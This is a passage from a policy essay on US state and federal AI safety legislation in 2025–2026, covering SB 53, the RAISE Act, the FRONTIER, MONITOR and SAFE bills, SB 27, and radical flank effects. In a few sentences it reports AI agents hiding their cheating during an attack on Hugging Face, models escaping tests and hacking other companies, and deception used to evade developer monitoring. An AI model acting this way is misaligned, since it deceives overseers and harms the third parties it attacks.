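| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
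| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum first penalty fell from $100 million to $1 million. SB 53 still gives officials information they would otherwise lack. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the serious incidents defined in state law include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face, so a reporting duty of this kind covers a realistic danger, although a developer can report the deception and carry on.

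Disagreement helps to explain why transparency survived. People who think a catastrophe is near can accept disclosure as a first step, and those who doubt it can accept disclosure as a low-burden way to find out. Nearly all respondents to GovAI's 2023 survey approved of the same practices, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto cannot fully explain it, because SB 53 also applies only to large models and puts most of its duties on the richest developers. Industry lobbying probably contributed, and his national ambitions may have too. By 2025 the leading companies had also been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them imposed little extra burden.

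### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed the same pattern. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

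In both states, most legislators voted to limit releases, but the governor prevented it. If expert disagreement alone had produced the weaker laws, it should have divided the legislatures too. Companies can focus their lobbying on a governor, who also has more to lose than a legislator if a large employer leaves the state. Disagreement among experts may mainly have given the governors a respectable reason to do what they already preferred.

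Illinois then adopted one of the duties that California had lost. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required yearly audits.

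Supporters of gradual reform can cite this sequence as evidence that a modest law leads to stronger ones. But the laws could also have grown stronger simply because each new model frightened legislators more than the last.

### Reactions to the call for a slower pace

Amodei published his plan to pace the frontier in September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

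White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Altman responded favourably and promised to give outside evaluators the same employee-like access. Musk supported the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct but parts of it needed more thought.

Other companies were less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg kept Meta out of any coordinated slowdown and said each company should make sure its own technology is safe, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators, but he wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and did not want a handful of organisations to control AI. Developers would buy fewer chips in a slowdown, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that he disagreed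 with almost everything Amodei said about AI, though White reports that Nvidia was expected at a meeting King Charles was to host on AI's risks.

President Trump rejected a slowdown because China might catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay also calls a Chinese lead a grave danger, but he and Trump disagree about whether the United States is far enough ahead to use some of its lead for caution. Better measurements of the lead could narrow that dispute, but they would not change Zuckerberg's position, because he objects to coordination itself.

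China's foreign ministry called the American warnings fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. But the country's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. Chinese officials may therefore be more willing to discuss security than a slowdown. For example, they might be interested in an offer to share information about escaped AI agents even while refusing any limit on training.

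Anthropic and OpenAI quickly adopted embedded evaluators, the part of Amodei's plan that required the least sacrifice from them. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's support still involved some sacrifice, since it postponed its stock market debut beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

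By December the administration had accepted a good deal of oversight but not a slowdown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval of advanced models before release. People who want to keep a national lead can support both measures, because a stolen or uncontrollable model does not help the country that built it.

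### The first proposals in Congress

The federal debate began in July with the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) addressed incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte wanted one national standard for transparency and safety instead of fifty different state laws.

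The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought the bill would leave a gap. It would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and permanently, but it relied on private organisations to check developers' safety work, and a market for such services would take years to develop. The bill also left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July letter about tools for pacing frontier AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, track how much research AI systems do on their successors. A slowdown would require such tracking, but the bill would not slow anyone down. Legislators could easily endorse this part of the employees' demand.

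Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators did not expect either to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at DeepMind speaking personally, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

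The ban might also cover more than its supporters intend. Sanders and Casar's official summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies already sell models that outperform most people at many mental tasks. A court might have to decide whether those products are illegal, which would give opponents an easy argument against the whole bill.

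In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would prevent stronger regulation. On this view, a weak law can be worse than none because Congress may not return to the subject for years. Anthropic could answer that passing a weak law does more good than failing to pass a strong one, but Amodei himself asked for a much stronger law the following month.

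### The stronger bills of December

Three bills were competing by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would not, and Obernolte no longer formally sponsored it.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who could stop a model | Position it comes closest to |
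|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original | Transparency, with private organisations checking safety work | The developer | Light duties under one national standard |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | The government, if the model is dangerous | Binding duties that leave developers much discretion |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations and approval before release | The government, by refusing approval | Licensing |
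| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, federal safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The Commerce Secretary | Binding duties, with power to impose a limited slowdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new department sets rules | The new department, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations | A halt |

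Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act grew out of his interest in embedded evaluators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted the law to require them everywhere, because otherwise only companies that volunteered would have them.

The SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who do not depend on developers for their next contract, but CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. Independent organisations might recruit more easily, but few exist yet. The choice between the two bills therefore depends partly on whether Congress can fix CAISI faster than the independent evaluation industry can grow.

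SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, slightly later than Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder. Someone with his timelines would care most about the emergency power to halt a model, which would take effect almost immediately.

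None of these proposals had become law by early December. SAFE was still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy. Schiff did not introduce MONITOR until 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Disagreement among practitioners explains why the bills vary better than it explains why they have grown stronger. One obvious cause of the stronger bills is the attack on Hugging Face. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justifies SAFE partly by pointing to models that escape their tests and hack other companies. The November midterms were another cause. In *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, Gonzalez (2026) reported fears that the chance to regulate would end with the midterms, but the Democrats won and legislators introduced stronger bills afterwards.

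### California's attempt to set a speed limit

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced another set of bills. The package includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown plans revive another idea from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

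The most detailed attempt to slow development is SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would begin in April 2027:

- A developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research.
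- For some time after finishing a model, a developer could test it and sell it but not use it to automate further research.

A company can now use a new model internally for months before customers see it. SB 27's second limit would let customers have the model first and make the company wait before using it to build the next one. This targets recursive self-improvement without depriving the public of new products, so it partly answers Barnett's complaint about the harm from delay. But California cannot bind a laboratory in China, and a company might move research out of the state.

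Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses it, after concluding that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away. He says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have been too worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. His view of the bill changed with his timelines, as Campos thought people's views of interventions should.

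### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Many campaigners believe that an extreme demand makes a moderate one easier to pass, because legislators will find an audit reasonable compared with a ban. Others fear that calling for a ban makes everyone who talks about AI risk look unreasonable, including people who only want audits. Sociologists call the first result a positive "radical flank effect" and the second a negative one.

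The best-known historical evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. Herbert Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found that moderate organisations received more money from outside donors as radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates against the radicals, but many other things were changing at the same time.

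Experiments can separate these causes better. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) told 2,772 participants about invented factions of the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

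That distinction matters for AI because Sanders, MIRI and the 2023 letter made radical demands by ordinary means, such as bills, books and petitions. If the experiments' results apply to them, asking for a ban should do little to make audits look moderate. But the participants were members of the public deciding which group to support, and a senator choosing between bills may pay more attention to what the bills would do.

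The three episodes fit the positive effect only loosely. Governments became much more active in the months after the 2023 letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed them. SB 53 passed a year after SB 1047 failed, and the defeat may have made transparency look like a safe compromise. But the academics' advice and the companies' voluntary frameworks could have produced the same result without the defeat.

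The order of events in 2026 is also ambiguous. The December bills followed Sanders's proposal and were stronger than the original FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic's weaker draft also followed the proposal, so a well-publicised call for a ban did not stop a leading company from asking for less. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. If he is right, his bill may have reflected the shift toward stronger policy as much as it caused it. Mowshowitz attributes the new respectability of bills like SB 27 to events.

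There is less evidence of the negative effect. Trump dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces", without distinguishing people who want audits from people who want a ban, but his administration later demanded audits. SAFE gained a Republican supporter two months after two of the most left-wing members of Congress proposed a ban. Some legislators may have refused to meet moderate groups because of the proposed ban, but there would be no public record of it.

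The federal bills are not yet evidence for or against the claim, which is about which laws pass, because Congress has passed none of them. The episodes suggest that a modest federal law forbidding states to go further is a more practical danger for both kinds of campaigner. If the original FRONTIER Act had become law in July, it might well have blocked SB 27. A group that wants a slowdown can support an audit law at little risk if it lets states pass stricter laws, as SAFE's sponsors say theirs would, but should hesitate if it doesn't.

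Researchers could test directly whether radical proposals make lawmakers less receptive to moderate ones. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and an advocacy group could send all of their offices the same proposal for independent audits. A randomly chosen half would first receive a proposal to ban superintelligence. If fewer offices in that half agreed to a meeting about audits, the moderates would have good reason to complain about the radicals.
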